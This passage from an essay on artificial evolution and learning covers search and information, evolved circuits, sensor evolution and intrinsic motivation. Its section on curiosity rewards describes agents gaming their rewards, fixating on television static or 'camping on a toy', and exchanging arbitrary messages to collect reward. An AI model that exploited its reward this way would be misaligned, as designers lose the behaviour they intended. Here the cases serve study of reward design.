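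That comparison makes the problem easy in the way Ashby described, by giving credit for each correct letter separately. A searcher could try all 27 symbols in each place and finish within 28 × 27, or 756, tests. Each score is a whole number from 0 to 28, so it carries at most $\log_2 29$, or about 4.9, bits. The searcher collects the 133 bits from the scoring rule a few at a time. Dembski and Marks are therefore right that the weasel program's answer was in its fitness function, where Dawkins had typed it in. He wanted to show how much faster cumulative selection is than waiting for a single lucky guess, and he warned in the book that evolution has no distant target of this kind.

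Dembski draws a much larger conclusion, that the information was there from the start and that intelligence is its only known source. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) argues that any search technique will on average work only as well as blind search. A good search must therefore itself be found, as *The Conservation of Information* (Dembski, 2006) had already argued, and finding it is no easier than solving the original problem. One version of the claim follows from averages. If 1,000 possible searches have an average success rate of 1 in 1,000, at most 10 of them can have a success rate of 1 in 10 or better. In general, if the average success rate is $p$, at most a fraction $p/q$ of the searches can reach success rate $q$. The probability of picking one of them blindly is therefore at most $p/q$, which corresponds to at least $\log_2(q/p)$ bits, the active information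 again. Dembski's position seems to have changed little. In *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future, he discusses a law by which searches only redistribute existing information.

The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to the world only if the search came from a pool whose average is no better than guessing. Häggström disputes that premise. Nobody thinks blind search could produce an animal, and he accepts that it would probably need at least $10^{1000}$ attempts. But if nature had assigned fitness to DNA sequences by a uniform draw, a sequence that differed from a healthy person's by a single letter would be no more likely to work than a completely random one. Given the human mutation rate, none of us would be alive. In reality, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, and selection of small changes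 exploits this clustering. Häggström sees it as an example of a pattern found throughout science, that like causes tend to have like effects.

*Fitness surfaces and searches* (Felsenstein and English, 2015) similarly argues that ordinary physics already makes fitness surfaces much smoother than random ones, because most things interact only weakly with whatever is far away. *Icons of ID* (The Panda's Thumb, 2004) reports that Wolpert himself called Dembski's use of the theorem "fatally informal and imprecise".

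Dembski can still ask why physics is so regular, but that question is about the universe in general, and answering it wouldn't show that anyone had specified an eye or a wing. Clustering makes gradual improvement possible without determining what the improvements will be, whereas Dawkins's scoring rule can only guide a search to the line stored in it.

### Testing for a property

Many criteria, unlike the weasel's, test for a property that the designer can describe without being able to produce an example. Sorting networks are judged by such a criterion. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order, and engineers want as few comparators as possible. For 16 inputs, R. C. Bose and Raj Nelson had a network of 65 comparators in 1962, and later designers reduced the number until Milton Green reached 60 in 1969.

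W. Daniel Hillis evolved sorting networks in "Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure" (1990). He scored each network by how many test patterns it put in order. With ordinary selection, his best network needed 65 comparators. Many networks had become good at most patterns, so most tests no longer distinguished between them. He then let the tests evolve as well. Small sets of patterns scored higher when networks failed to sort them, so the tests shifted toward whatever the current networks did badly. With this change, the best network needed 61 comparators.

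Hillis's evolved network has 61 comparators, one more than Green's 60, though retellings sometimes present it as a machine beating human designers. Hillis had also started his networks with Green's first 32 comparators. A network that sorts every pattern of 0s and 1s will sort any numbers, so a complete test for 16 inputs has $2^{16}$, or 65,536, patterns. After Green's first 32 comparators, only 168 different patterns can reach the rest of the network, so evolution had a much easier task in finding the other 29 than the full 65,536 would suggest. A few years later, Hugues Juillé used an evolutionary search to find a 13-input network with 45 comparators, one fewer than the best known at the time, which showed that such methods could improve on human designs in this field.

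Hillis needed only a short test to select among a huge number of possible networks. Each comparator joins one of 120 possible pairs of lines, so there are $120^{60}$, or about $10^{125}$, ways to write down 60 comparators. The test takes only a few lines of code, and a computer can run the 65,536 patterns through a given network in a moment. The code specifies what sorting is but contains no information about which lines to compare first.

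AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, applied the same kind of test to a much-studied problem in mathematics. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to candidate computer programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the results, and the better programs appear in the prompts for further changes. One task was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are tables of numbers, with as few multiplications of individual entries as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 7 instead of 8 for 2 × 2 matrices, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7, or 49, for 4 × 4. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

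A scheme of this sort has an exact test. It consists of 48 products, and for each one it lists 16 coefficients for each input matrix and 16 for the output. The scheme is correct if

$$\sum_{r=1}^{48} u_{r,i}\, v_{r,j}\, w_{r,k} = T_{ijk}$$

for all values of $i$, $j$ and $k$ from 1 to 16, where $T_{ijk}$ is a known table of 0s and 1s. That makes 4,096 equations, which anyone can check without knowing where the coefficients came from.

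AlphaEvolve's result was new in a narrower sense than news reports suggested when they called it the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years. Shmuel Winograd had multiplied 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications in 1968, and Abraham Waksman with 46 in 1970. Their methods work only if $ab = ba$, which is true of numbers but not of matrices in general, so they can't be used on larger and larger blocks the way Strassen's can. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had found a scheme with 47 that can be used this way, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In June 2025, within weeks of AlphaEvolve's result, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic improved on it with a scheme that also uses 48 multiplications but doesn't need complex numbers.

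### Does a search add information?

A network that passes the test is in one sense nothing new. A programmer could write a few lines of code that list all networks of 60 comparators in alphabetical order and print the first that sorts. The code would never finish in practice, but it determines the answer completely. Mathematicians define the information in an object as the length of the shortest program that prints it, written $K(x)$. If a deterministic search finds $x$ with the help of a test, then

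$$K(x) \le K(\text{test}) + K(\text{search}) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant. The solution can't contain more information, in this sense, than the test and the search procedure together. Random choices add only the random numbers used, and those say nothing about sorting until the test has picked among their results.

The same holds for the number 8,051, which is the product of two primes. The number determines the primes, so finding them adds no information. But someone who has just read "8,051" has to do some work to learn that they are 83 and 97. Likewise, the theorems of geometry add nothing to the axioms, yet mathematicians who have proved them know much more than someone who has only memorised the axioms. A search saves other people the computation, and when listing every possibility would take longer than the age of the universe, that saving is most of what people mean by a discovery.

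This weakens the claim that searches only redistribute information. The claim may be true of the quantity that Dembski measures, but it would also be true of every mathematical proof. It is false for the robots in the corridor if we count only the information in what the programmer wrote. Their trials added information about the physical world, because each score depended on real wheels, sensors and walls and couldn't have been computed from the formula alone.

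### Deutsch's random robot

The physicist David Deutsch is unconvinced that artificial evolution has created any knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he considers experiments in which robots evolve the ability to walk. The programmer typically designs a language for the robot's control programs and a way of varying them, both of which incorporate a lot of thought about walking. Good ideas often solve problems their author never considered, a property Deutsch calls reach. He suspects that when such a robot walks well, people mistake the reach of the programmer's ideas for the creativity of evolution.

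Deutsch proposes a test that uses the same robot but replaces its program with random numbers. Mutation consists of random errors in that raw code, without a specially designed language, and the evolution runs for as long as anyone likes. If the robot ever walks better than it did at the start, he will admit that he was wrong.

His complaint fits Hillis's experiment rather well, since more than half of the 61 comparators came from Green. It also applies to AlphaEvolve, which started its matrix work from a standard optimisation program written by people. But the proposed test removes too much. In raw machine code, changing one number usually makes a program crash or do something unrelated, so similar programs don't behave similarly. This is close to Häggström's shuffled deck, where no method of selection can work. A designed language makes similar programs behave similarly again. It may also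 contain knowledge of walking, if its commands include "swing the left leg". These two contributions can be separated, but a failure on Deutsch's test wouldn't show which one was missing.

Living things didn't evolve legs from random chemistry either. Billions of years of selection had already produced genes and patterns of growth that make small changes tolerable. So a fairer experiment would keep a general-purpose language and remove everything specific to the task. Floreano and Mondada's first robots came fairly close, because their networks began with random weights and could represent useless driving as easily as good driving, although people had chosen the sensors and connections. Evolving hardware has occasionally gone beyond even those choices, as when a circuit became a radio receiver.

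### Criteria that were themselves selected

In "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes" (1960), the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge comes from producing variants without knowing in advance which will succeed, and then keeping those that do. The variants are "blind" only in this sense, and needn't be random.

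Most learning looks much better informed than blind trial and error. A hungry animal tries things and keeps eating whatever tastes sweet, instead of eating everything and dying of its mistakes. Campbell calls taste a *vicarious selector*, a criterion inside the animal that stands in for survival. Vision similarly lets an animal rule out some paths without trying them. "Evolutionary Epistemology" (1974) arranges these shortcuts in a hierarchy that runs from simple movement through habit, instinct and memory to language and science. Each level replaces slow and dangerous trials with quicker and safer ones. Each shortcut contains knowledge about the environment that had to be acquired through an earlier round of blind variation and selection.

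Campbell and Dembski agree that a good criterion already contains knowledge, but they differ about where that knowledge ultimately comes from. On Campbell's account, sweetness was worth pursuing because animals that pursued it survived more often, and nobody has to define survival. The knowledge comes from survival acting as a crude filter in a fairly regular world. The resulting criteria can be wrong, as with saccharin, which is sweet but contains no energy.

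Deutsch's programmer belongs to the same hierarchy. When she writes a fitness function for walking, she passes on a vicarious selector that she got from her education and evolution, much as genes pass on a taste for sugar. The machine does contain her knowledge, but calling that knowledge the ultimate source doesn't explain how she got it.

The comparison fails when a criterion needs correcting. If animals inherit a taste for something poisonous, they leave fewer descendants and the taste becomes rarer. But when Peter Krcah's formula for jumping produced creatures that didn't jump, Krcah had to notice the failure and write another formula, so the selection among criteria took place in his head. Before crediting a trained system with knowledge of what is worth aiming at, as well as how to achieve it, we should ask whether failure can change the criterion without such a person.

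### Who supplied what

Listing each contribution separately makes the disputes above easier to judge. "Environment" here includes the mathematical facts that determine whether a candidate passes, since neither the designer nor the search can change them.

| Case | Designer | Environment | Data | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel program | The whole line, through the scoring rule | Nothing | One line of *Hamlet* | The order in which it found the letters |
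| Robot that recharged | The formula, arena, battery and network | How the wheels, walls and light behaved in each trial | None | An internal signal for position and when to turn back |
| Hillis's 61-comparator network | The definition of sorting and the rules for breeding | Which networks in fact sort | Green's first 32 comparators | The other 29 comparators, and tests that exposed weaknesses |
| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | The equations, the evaluator and a starting program | Which coefficients satisfy the equations | The code and mathematics in Gemini's training text | Changes to the program, and the coefficients themselves |

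The credit for a solution can't be divided among these entries. Hillis's result depended on both the search, which produced candidates, and the test, which determined which ones were selected. The only way to estimate what one ingredient contributes is to remove it and run the process again.

DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication with parts of the system removed or replaced. In some runs, the researchers removed the evolutionary loop, so the language model kept working from the initial program. In others, they used only a small model in place of the usual mixture. Both changes made the results worse, so neither the model's prior knowledge nor the repeated selection accounts for the performance by itself. The experiment can't show how much of the useful prior knowledge came from particular mathematicians whose work was in Gemini's training data, because that would require retraining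 the model without that work.

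## Can a system acquire senses and categories its designer did not supply?

The designers of the Khepera let its controllers evolve but not its sensors, so selection could not have given it hearing. Peter Cariani (1998) classifies devices by whether they can escape such limits. He divides every device into sensors that turn events into internal states, effectors that turn internal states into actions, and a coordinating part that links the two.

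| Type of device | What experience can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | Most production-line robots |
| Adaptive coordination | Which action follows which sensor reading | A trainable classifier |
| Adaptive sensing or effecting | The sensors or effectors themselves | The immune system, which keeps making new antibodies |

*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues) compares the middle row to forming new words from a given alphabet and the last row to adding letters. One Khepera robot learned to tell from an object's size whether its gripper could lift the object, which is comparable to forming a new word. The standard Khepera has sixteen sensor channels with 1,024 possible values each, which gives $1024^{16}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$, combined readings. A learning algorithm can group these readings in any way, but none of the readings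 registers sound.

Cariani's reason for drawing the line there is that no calculation can make up for information the sensors never collected. Suppose a machine has to separate edible from poisonous mushrooms and measures only weight and width. If an edible mushroom and a poisonous one match on both, the machine gets the same two numbers and must treat them alike, however long it trains. Information theory has a general form of this. If $Y$ is the correct category, $X$ the sensor readings and $g$ any calculation on them, then

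$$I(Y; g(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. A calculation can lose information about the mushroom but can't add any, whereas a colour sensor might settle the matter.

Cariani's own illustration is less decisive. He plots some A's and B's by two features, and no straight line separates them. He then adds a third feature, whether the letter is plain or outlined, which makes a clean division possible. But if no A occupies the same point as a B, a curved boundary could have separated them without the third feature. A new sensor is necessary only when members of different categories give the same readings on the existing sensors, as with the mushrooms.

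A device that chooses its own kinds of input has what Cariani calls epistemic autonomy, meaning that what it can find out is partly independent of its designer.

### The dish that grew an ear

The only artefacts Cariani knew of that had built their own sensors were made by Gordon Pask, a British cyberneticist. In the late 1950s, Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to an electrical supply. Bird and Di Paolo report in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* that iron threads grew between electrodes where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the surrounding liquid, so it draws more current and tends to last, while a thread without current dissolves. Because the supply could provide only limited current, the threads competed for it.

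Pask rewarded the dish by supplying more current, which allowed more thread to grow but didn't determine where or in what form. *The Natural History of Networks* (Pask, 1960) explains how this could produce a sensor. Threads are slightly sensitive to many disturbances, including vibration and acidity. If vibration changes the state of one region and that change brings more current, the region grows and multiplies, making the network more sensitive to vibration. Disturbances that never lead to a reward come to have little effect.

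Pask's friend Stafford Beer, who did operations research for a steel company, remembered the night in 1956 or 1957 when they first tried this with sound. They had been cutting threads and watching them grow back, and they wanted a disturbance that nothing in the dish had been prepared for. At dawn they hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street, and Pask, watching the cell, said, "It's growing an ear." This is weak evidence, because Beer couldn't recall exactly how they had delivered the reward, and his story doesn't specify whether the traffic noise reached the dish as vibration or as an electrical signal. If it was electrical, the microphone they had supplied was what detected the sound.

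Pask's later experiments had a more definite result. A network first came to respond to a 50 Hz tone and then, with more training, to distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, put the training time at about half a day. Pask also grew networks that detected magnetism and differences in acidity. British mains current alternates at 50 Hz and electrical equipment often hums at 100 Hz, so the threads may have been responding to stray current rather than sound. The later retellings don't mention any check for this.

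### The circuit that became a radio

Paul Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, not a sensor. An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, and he wanted a rate of 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted to do without one. His apparatus connected ten transistors through about 1,500 programmable switches. A genetic algorithm set the switches, and a computer built each candidate in less than a millisecond and measured the real circuit's output.

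Early trials that rewarded only oscillation ran into the bootstrap problem, because networks of transistors very rarely oscillate by chance. Layzell solved it by also rewarding the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. Ten of his twenty runs then produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency.

Some circuits scored well without being oscillators. On an oscilloscope, Bird and Layzell saw that these circuits produced weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory. The fitness test took 20 samples over two thousandths of a second, and the radio signals stayed steady long enough for the circuits to score well.

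A radio receiver needs an aerial and a very high input impedance, so that it draws almost no current from the faint signal. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch provided an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near and fell again if the person was earthed. This confirmed the high impedance but not the source of the signal. Bird and Layzell write only that "it seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals, and report no test such as shielding the board or switching off the nearby PCs.

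Their explanation is still plausible, because other circuits in the same series relied on equally unlikely things. Some used the oscilloscope as part of their wiring and stopped working when the researchers unplugged it. Others oscillated until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

### Is the new category the system's own?

In both experiments a person chose the criterion, but nobody designed the sensor. Bird and colleagues had to correct their 2003 account of the radio on this point, because an editorial change had made it read as if the researchers had arranged the aerial. The journal printed an erratum attributing the arrangement to the circuits.

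Pask and Beer, however, decided that the dish should respond to sound, and the threads only gave it a way to do so, whereas nobody in Layzell's laboratory had asked for a response to radio. Bird and Layzell count both devices as epistemically autonomous because neither was restricted to channels that an experimenter had specified, and they say the radio determined the nature of its own knowledge of the world.

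That claim is too strong for the radio, which had a new sense but no category. A category sorts things into groups that the system treats differently. The radio passed a signal to its output, but there is no sign that it used the signal to tell situations apart. Selection did not favour it for keeping track of PCs either, since a similar signal from any other source would have scored just as well. Pask's ear did treat two tones differently, but he had picked the tones, so the category came from him.

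A convincing example would combine the two. The robot in Floreano and Mondada's charging arena might, for instance, have evolvable circuitry, and its descendants might come to detect electrical interference from the charger and steer by it when their batteries ran low. The designers would have chosen the fitness formula without considering radio signals. The signal would guide the robot's behaviour, and the circuitry would have survived because the signal indicated where the charger was. On the selection-history theories of meaning discussed earlier, that is enough for the category to belong to the robot. Requiring the robot to choose its own criterion as well would be too strict, because the same requirement would imply that echolocation doesn't belong to bats, which didn't choose the standard by which it counted as useful.

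The experimenters supplied material that was already sensitive to sound or radio, but evolution in nature also starts from whatever happens to respond a little. Bird and Layzell give the example of a bone that supported the gills in early fish, later propped up the jaw, and eventually became part of the mammalian ear.

A system that acquires new senses depends on its criterion at least as much as before. Cariani observes that once a device can restructure itself in response to feedback, its performance depends more on the goals implicit in the evaluation and less on the device's particular history. A robot that can grow whatever sensor it needs will be better at pursuing its designer's criterion, even if that criterion is badly written.

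### Can software do the same?

Bird and Layzell think it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a new sensor. The programmer of a simulation has to specify how each stimulus affects each sensor, and can include only the parts of the environment that seem relevant, because simulating more would take too long. A simulated circuit can't pick up radio waves, for example, unless the programmer has already thought to include them.

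Their laboratory work supports this. When they simulated evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real hardware, the simulated circuits didn't oscillate. They did simulate a circuit that relied on the oscilloscope, but only because they knew the oscilloscope was connected and added a resistor to represent it.

The argument works against simulations that contain a list of possible sensors. It would be weaker if it relied only on a program's physics being fixed in advance, since the laws of real physics are presumably fixed too. In *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, Taylor (2003) proposed a way to do without the list. His environment is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly change state according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A genome constrains what happens in the grid, and the resulting activity is the organism's body. The body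 and its surroundings are made of the same cells and follow the same rule, so the programmer doesn't have to define any sensors, and almost any process in the grid could come to act as one.

The best-known cellular automaton, John Conway's Game of Life, shows why this might work. Its rule only counts live neighbours, yet a five-cell pattern called a glider travels across the grid and can set off changes where it arrives. An organism that evolved to react to gliders would have a sense that the rule made possible but the programmer neither specified nor foresaw.

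Taylor's abstract describes a design and its expected advantages but reports no evolved sensor. Even if the design fully worked, its organisms could sense only what happens in the grid, whereas a physical circuit is exposed to everything in the room, including things the experimenter doesn't know about. Bird and colleagues called it undecided whether computation alone can generate new primitives. The answer depends partly on what "new" means. Taylor's organisms could qualify if it means "unforeseen". If it means "not derivable from the rules", neither a deterministic program nor a deterministic universe could produce anything new.

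### Robots with changeable sensors

Roboticists have mostly avoided the problem by letting evolution choose among parts the designer supplies. Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, objects that sensor evolution is usually limited to selecting the number, type and position of those parts. In one experiment he describes, a genetic algorithm could change the positions and ranges of a robot's sensors. The robots ended up using fewer sensors than they were allowed, although nothing penalised extra ones. Using fewer sensors is useful, but they were all of the same kind.

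Braccini proposes inserting an adaptive layer, the metasensor, between the world and the robot's existing sensors. The metasensor has its own sensors and translates their readings into signals the robot can already detect. Adaptation changes only this translation, not the robot's controller. Braccini tested this in simulation in *Metasensor* (2025), a longer paper with the same main title. The robot had two light sensors and a fixed tendency to turn away from light. The metasensor had four sensors for detecting red patches of floor and could shine light on the robot's own sensors. A small neural network linked the metasensor's readings to its light output. A genetic algorithm evolved the network's weights under a fitness function that rewarded fast, straight driving away from the red patches, similar to the Khepera formula of 1994.

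The red patches covered about a third of the arena, so a robot that wandered evenly would spend about 333 of its 1,000 steps on them. The robot spent a median of 53.5 steps there with the best networks from 30 runs, and an average of 77.9 with a version Braccini wrote by hand. It avoided the patches fairly well without any change to its own program.

Whether this is a new category depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For the original robot alone, a light on the left used to mean a lamp and now means forbidden ground. This resembles what Cariani calls a prosthesis, such as a Geiger counter, which lets a person hear radiation as clicks. If the system includes the metasensor, however, then its floor sensors came from Braccini, and evolution found only a new mapping from their readings to actions, which is the middle row of Cariani's table.

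Braccini considers sensor evolution a matter of degree, depending on what the designer makes possible. He suggests using much less specific hardware, such as a chip that picks up electric fields from 10 MHz to 26.5 GHz. Evolution could then determine which signals in that range matter, and the metasensor would be more like the accidental radio.

### Do neural networks learn new categories?

An image classifier such as AlexNet learns features that nobody programmed, but it calculates all of them from pixels, so it belongs with the devices in Cariani's table that only learn new mappings. If two mushrooms look identical to an ordinary camera and differ only in ultraviolet light, a network trained only on ordinary photographs cannot learn to tell them apart.

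Cariani's paper also gives a more generous answer. He argues that a nervous system brings in a rich analogue copy of the stimulus, and that groups of neurons can form which respond to particular patterns in it. When such a group begins to switch behaviour, he counts it as a new internal sensor and allows that new basic features can arise this way. A learned panda detector does much the same, except that its network receives a scene that a camera has already turned into discrete numbers, whereas Cariani's neurons turn continuous activity into discrete categories. That is a weak reason to treat them differently, because it would mean that a network could gain new categories by performing the same calculation on analogue hardware.

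Supplying the pixels also does not seem to amount to supplying the categories. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, holds about 1.2 million bits, and such images can be sorted in a practically unlimited number of ways. A radiologist who learns to recognise early tumours has the same retinas as before, yet most people would say she has acquired a category. A network can acquire categories in the same sense, but only for differences that appear in its inputs.

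A system that acts can sometimes get past that limit without new sensors. A camera doesn't register weight, but a robot that pushes two identical-looking boxes and watches how far each one slides can sort the heavy from the light. Cariani calls this active measurement. The inequality still holds, because the push changes what the camera records. A network that controls a robot arm can do this, unlike one trained on a fixed collection of photographs. If the system can also use tools, Cariani sees no clear limit to what it could measure, other than the limits of science and technology.

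## Can a learning system set its own goals?

Even a robot that grows a sensor nobody designed still uses it to raise a score written by a person. Researchers have also tried to hand over part of the scoring. They have used computers to search for the reward, had agents calculate rewards from their own learning, and let agents pick goals or write their own exercises. These methods leave progressively more to the system, but the designer still fixes something in each of them.

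### Rewards that a search finds

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward expresses what the designer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. Their designer defines success with a fitness function, and a computer then looks for whatever reward makes a learning agent most successful by that measure. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later wrote the definition as

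$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

To evaluate a candidate reward $r_A$, the computer draws an environment $E$ from the distribution $P$ and runs agent $A$ there for one lifetime, during which the agent learns from $r_A$. This produces a history $h$ with fitness $F(h)$. The computer repeats this many times and averages the fitness. The optimal reward $r_A^*$ has the highest average fitness of all the rewards in $R_A$, the set that the agent can use.

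One of their experiments put an agent on a 6 × 6 grid for 75,000 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed from one life to the next. Fitness went up by one for every step on which the agent wasn't hungry, and a meal satisfied it for a single step. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink its thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best was:

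| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Since the agent is hungry nearly all the time, the top row matters most. It penalizes thirst slightly, by 0.04, although thirst doesn't appear in the fitness function. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Rewards that gave drinking much more weight kept the agent's thirst down but left it too little time to eat.

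An agent can achieve more fitness when it is rewarded for something other than fitness, which Singh and colleagues explain by the agent's limitations. An agent with unlimited time in a stable world, and a learning method sure to find the best behaviour, could be rewarded for eating alone, because it would eventually learn that drinking makes eating possible. Their agents had short lives. For such an agent, the reward can include what is true in every environment, that water is worth having, and the agent can then learn where the water is in its own environment.

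The gap was much larger in a second experiment. A simulated bird hunted for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and each time it ate, a new worm appeared in a different corridor. The bird couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's square, but it planned as if it could see everything. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps. Acting at random, it ate about 61. With the best reward function, which also rewarded it for doing things it hadn't done recently, it ate about 409.

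The same approach can produce something like play. In a third environment, food appeared in boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function penalized opening a box less than leaving it shut, so the agent spent the first half opening empty boxes and was ready when the food appeared. Singh and colleagues conclude that extrinsic motives such as hunger and intrinsic ones such as curiosity differ only in how directly they contribute to fitness.

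The search found a reward for relieving thirst that nobody had specified. But the researchers had chosen the fitness function, the environments and the agent's learning method, and they had allowed the reward to depend on thirst. If they had let it depend only on hunger, the search could not have found this reward.

In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for an update rule, not just a reward. An update rule determines how an agent changes after each experience. People normally design it, but Oh and colleagues used a neural network instead. The network received the agent's experience and produced targets for the agent to move its behaviour and predictions towards, including some predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. The researchers trained many agents with this rule in many environments and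 adjusted the network so that the agents collected more reward. The rule discovered on Atari games outperformed human-designed rules on those games and also worked on games that weren't used to discover it.

The immediate objective of these agents is thus largely a product of search, but the game scores that guided the search are not. In *Subjective functions*, Samuel Gershman (2025) explains that methods of this kind stay tied to an outside measure of performance because, without one, the learned objective could become empty, for instance by awarding the maximum reward to every output.

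### Rewards for curiosity

An intrinsic reward needs no score from outside once the agent is running. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a reward that the agent can compute from what it observes during its own life, without access to hidden facts about the environment. The simplest version is prediction error. The agent learns a model $f$ that predicts the next observation from the current state $s$ and action $a$, and its reward is the distance between the prediction and what happens:

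$$r = \lVert s' - f(s,a) \rVert$$

A reward for prediction errors sends the agent to unfamiliar places, which are hard to predict, and it fades as the agent's model improves. The reward fails when something can't be predicted at all. A robot in front of a television showing static will mispredict every frame, so it keeps earning the reward and may stay there for good.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner addressed this in 2007 with a reward for learning progress. As Gershman describes it, their agent looked for states where it expected its error to fall. The reward is the old error minus the new one. Suppose a robot has spent some time with each of three objects:

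| Object | Earlier error | Present error | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Television static | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wind-up toy | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Rewarding the robot for learning progress rather than prediction error shifts its preference from the static to the toy, until it has learned how the toy behaves. Belikov approximates learning progress by comparing the model's error on one observation before and after an update. If the update trained the model on that same observation, memorising a single frame of static would count as progress. The robot can avoid this by measuring error on observations the model wasn't trained on.

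Another remedy is to train a second model that works out which action led from one state to the next. Its internal features retain what the agent can influence and tend to drop the rest, so an agent that calculates its surprise from them should lose interest in static. But things that an agent can influence bring their own trouble, which shows up most clearly with a reward called empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid S = s)$$

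Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's action $A$ can determine the next state $S'$. An agent in the middle of an open grid can move to any of four squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of its moves leave it where it is, so it has only three possible outcomes, or about 1.6 bits. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore goes to places where it has more options. But if it finds a dial that it can turn to any of 1,000 positions in one move, it gets about 10 bits every time and has no reason to do anything else.

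Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and finds it in other rewards based on information. An agent rewarded for finding things out can throw a fair die forever, since each throw reveals one of six equally likely results. Two agents rewarded for influencing what they observe can collect the reward by exchanging arbitrary messages with predictable replies. The method Diversity Is All You Need rewards an agent for skills that a network can tell apart by the states they visit. If the agent starts in the centre of a circle, it can assign each skill a thin slice and barely leave the centre. Adding a reward for novelty pushes the agent outwards in this case, so combining rewards sometimes helps.

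Belikov thinks the problem probably can't be solved inside the agent. People with a gaming habit eventually stop because they have to eat, and he proposes giving artificial agents a similar constraint. Every action would cost energy, and an agent with little energy would move weakly and erratically. This would reduce its control over what happened next, and so its empowerment, until it left its toy to find food. The proposal is a plan for experiments and hasn't yet been shown to work. The energy constraint would also move the designer's influence from the reward to the surroundings, much as Floreano and Mondada did when they gave their robot a battery.

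### Goals that the agent picks

A curious agent has the same reward function whatever it is observing. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Cédric Colas and colleagues, surveys agents that go further by generating their own goals and pursuing them. "Autotelic" comes from the Greek words for self and goal. Such an agent's policy takes a goal $g$ as an input, so a single network can practise reaching a shelf and later a door. In the simplest case, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 when it is in the goal state and 0 otherwise.

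A system that sets its own goals still needs a way to choose among them. One common measure is competence progress, a form of learning progress that tracks improvement in achieving goals instead of in making predictions. By this measure, a robot should practise stacking blocks if its success rate at stacking has risen from 20 to 50 percent while its success rate at opening doors has stayed at 95 percent.

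Gershman looks for a general rule by which an agent should choose its goals. He calls such a rule a subjective function because it depends on the agent's state as well as on the task. He proposes that agents choose goals by expected prediction error, which is the total amount by which things will turn out better than the agent expects. He wants a goal to lose its attraction once the agent has mastered it, whereas an agent that chose the goal with the highest expected reward would pick the nearest easy goal again and again.

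The errors in question concern reward, not observations. They are the usual step-by-step errors of a reinforcement learner, with a reward $R_g$ and value estimates $\hat V_g$ for the goal $g$. At step $t$, the error is

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t)$$

and the expected prediction error from the starting state $s_0$ is

$$U_g(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_0 + \gamma\delta_1 + \gamma^2\delta_2 + \dots\right]$$

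Substituting the definition of $\delta_t$ into this sum gives the discounted rewards plus a chain of estimates:

$$\big(\gamma \hat V_g(s_1) - \hat V_g(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2 \hat V_g(s_2) - \gamma \hat V_g(s_1)\big) + \dots$$

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. Only $-\hat V_g(s_0)$ is left, because the estimates are bounded and $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero. The expected sum of the discounted rewards is the true value $V_g(s_0)$ of the agent's present way of acting, so

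$$U_g(s_0) = V_g(s_0) - \hat V_g(s_0)$$

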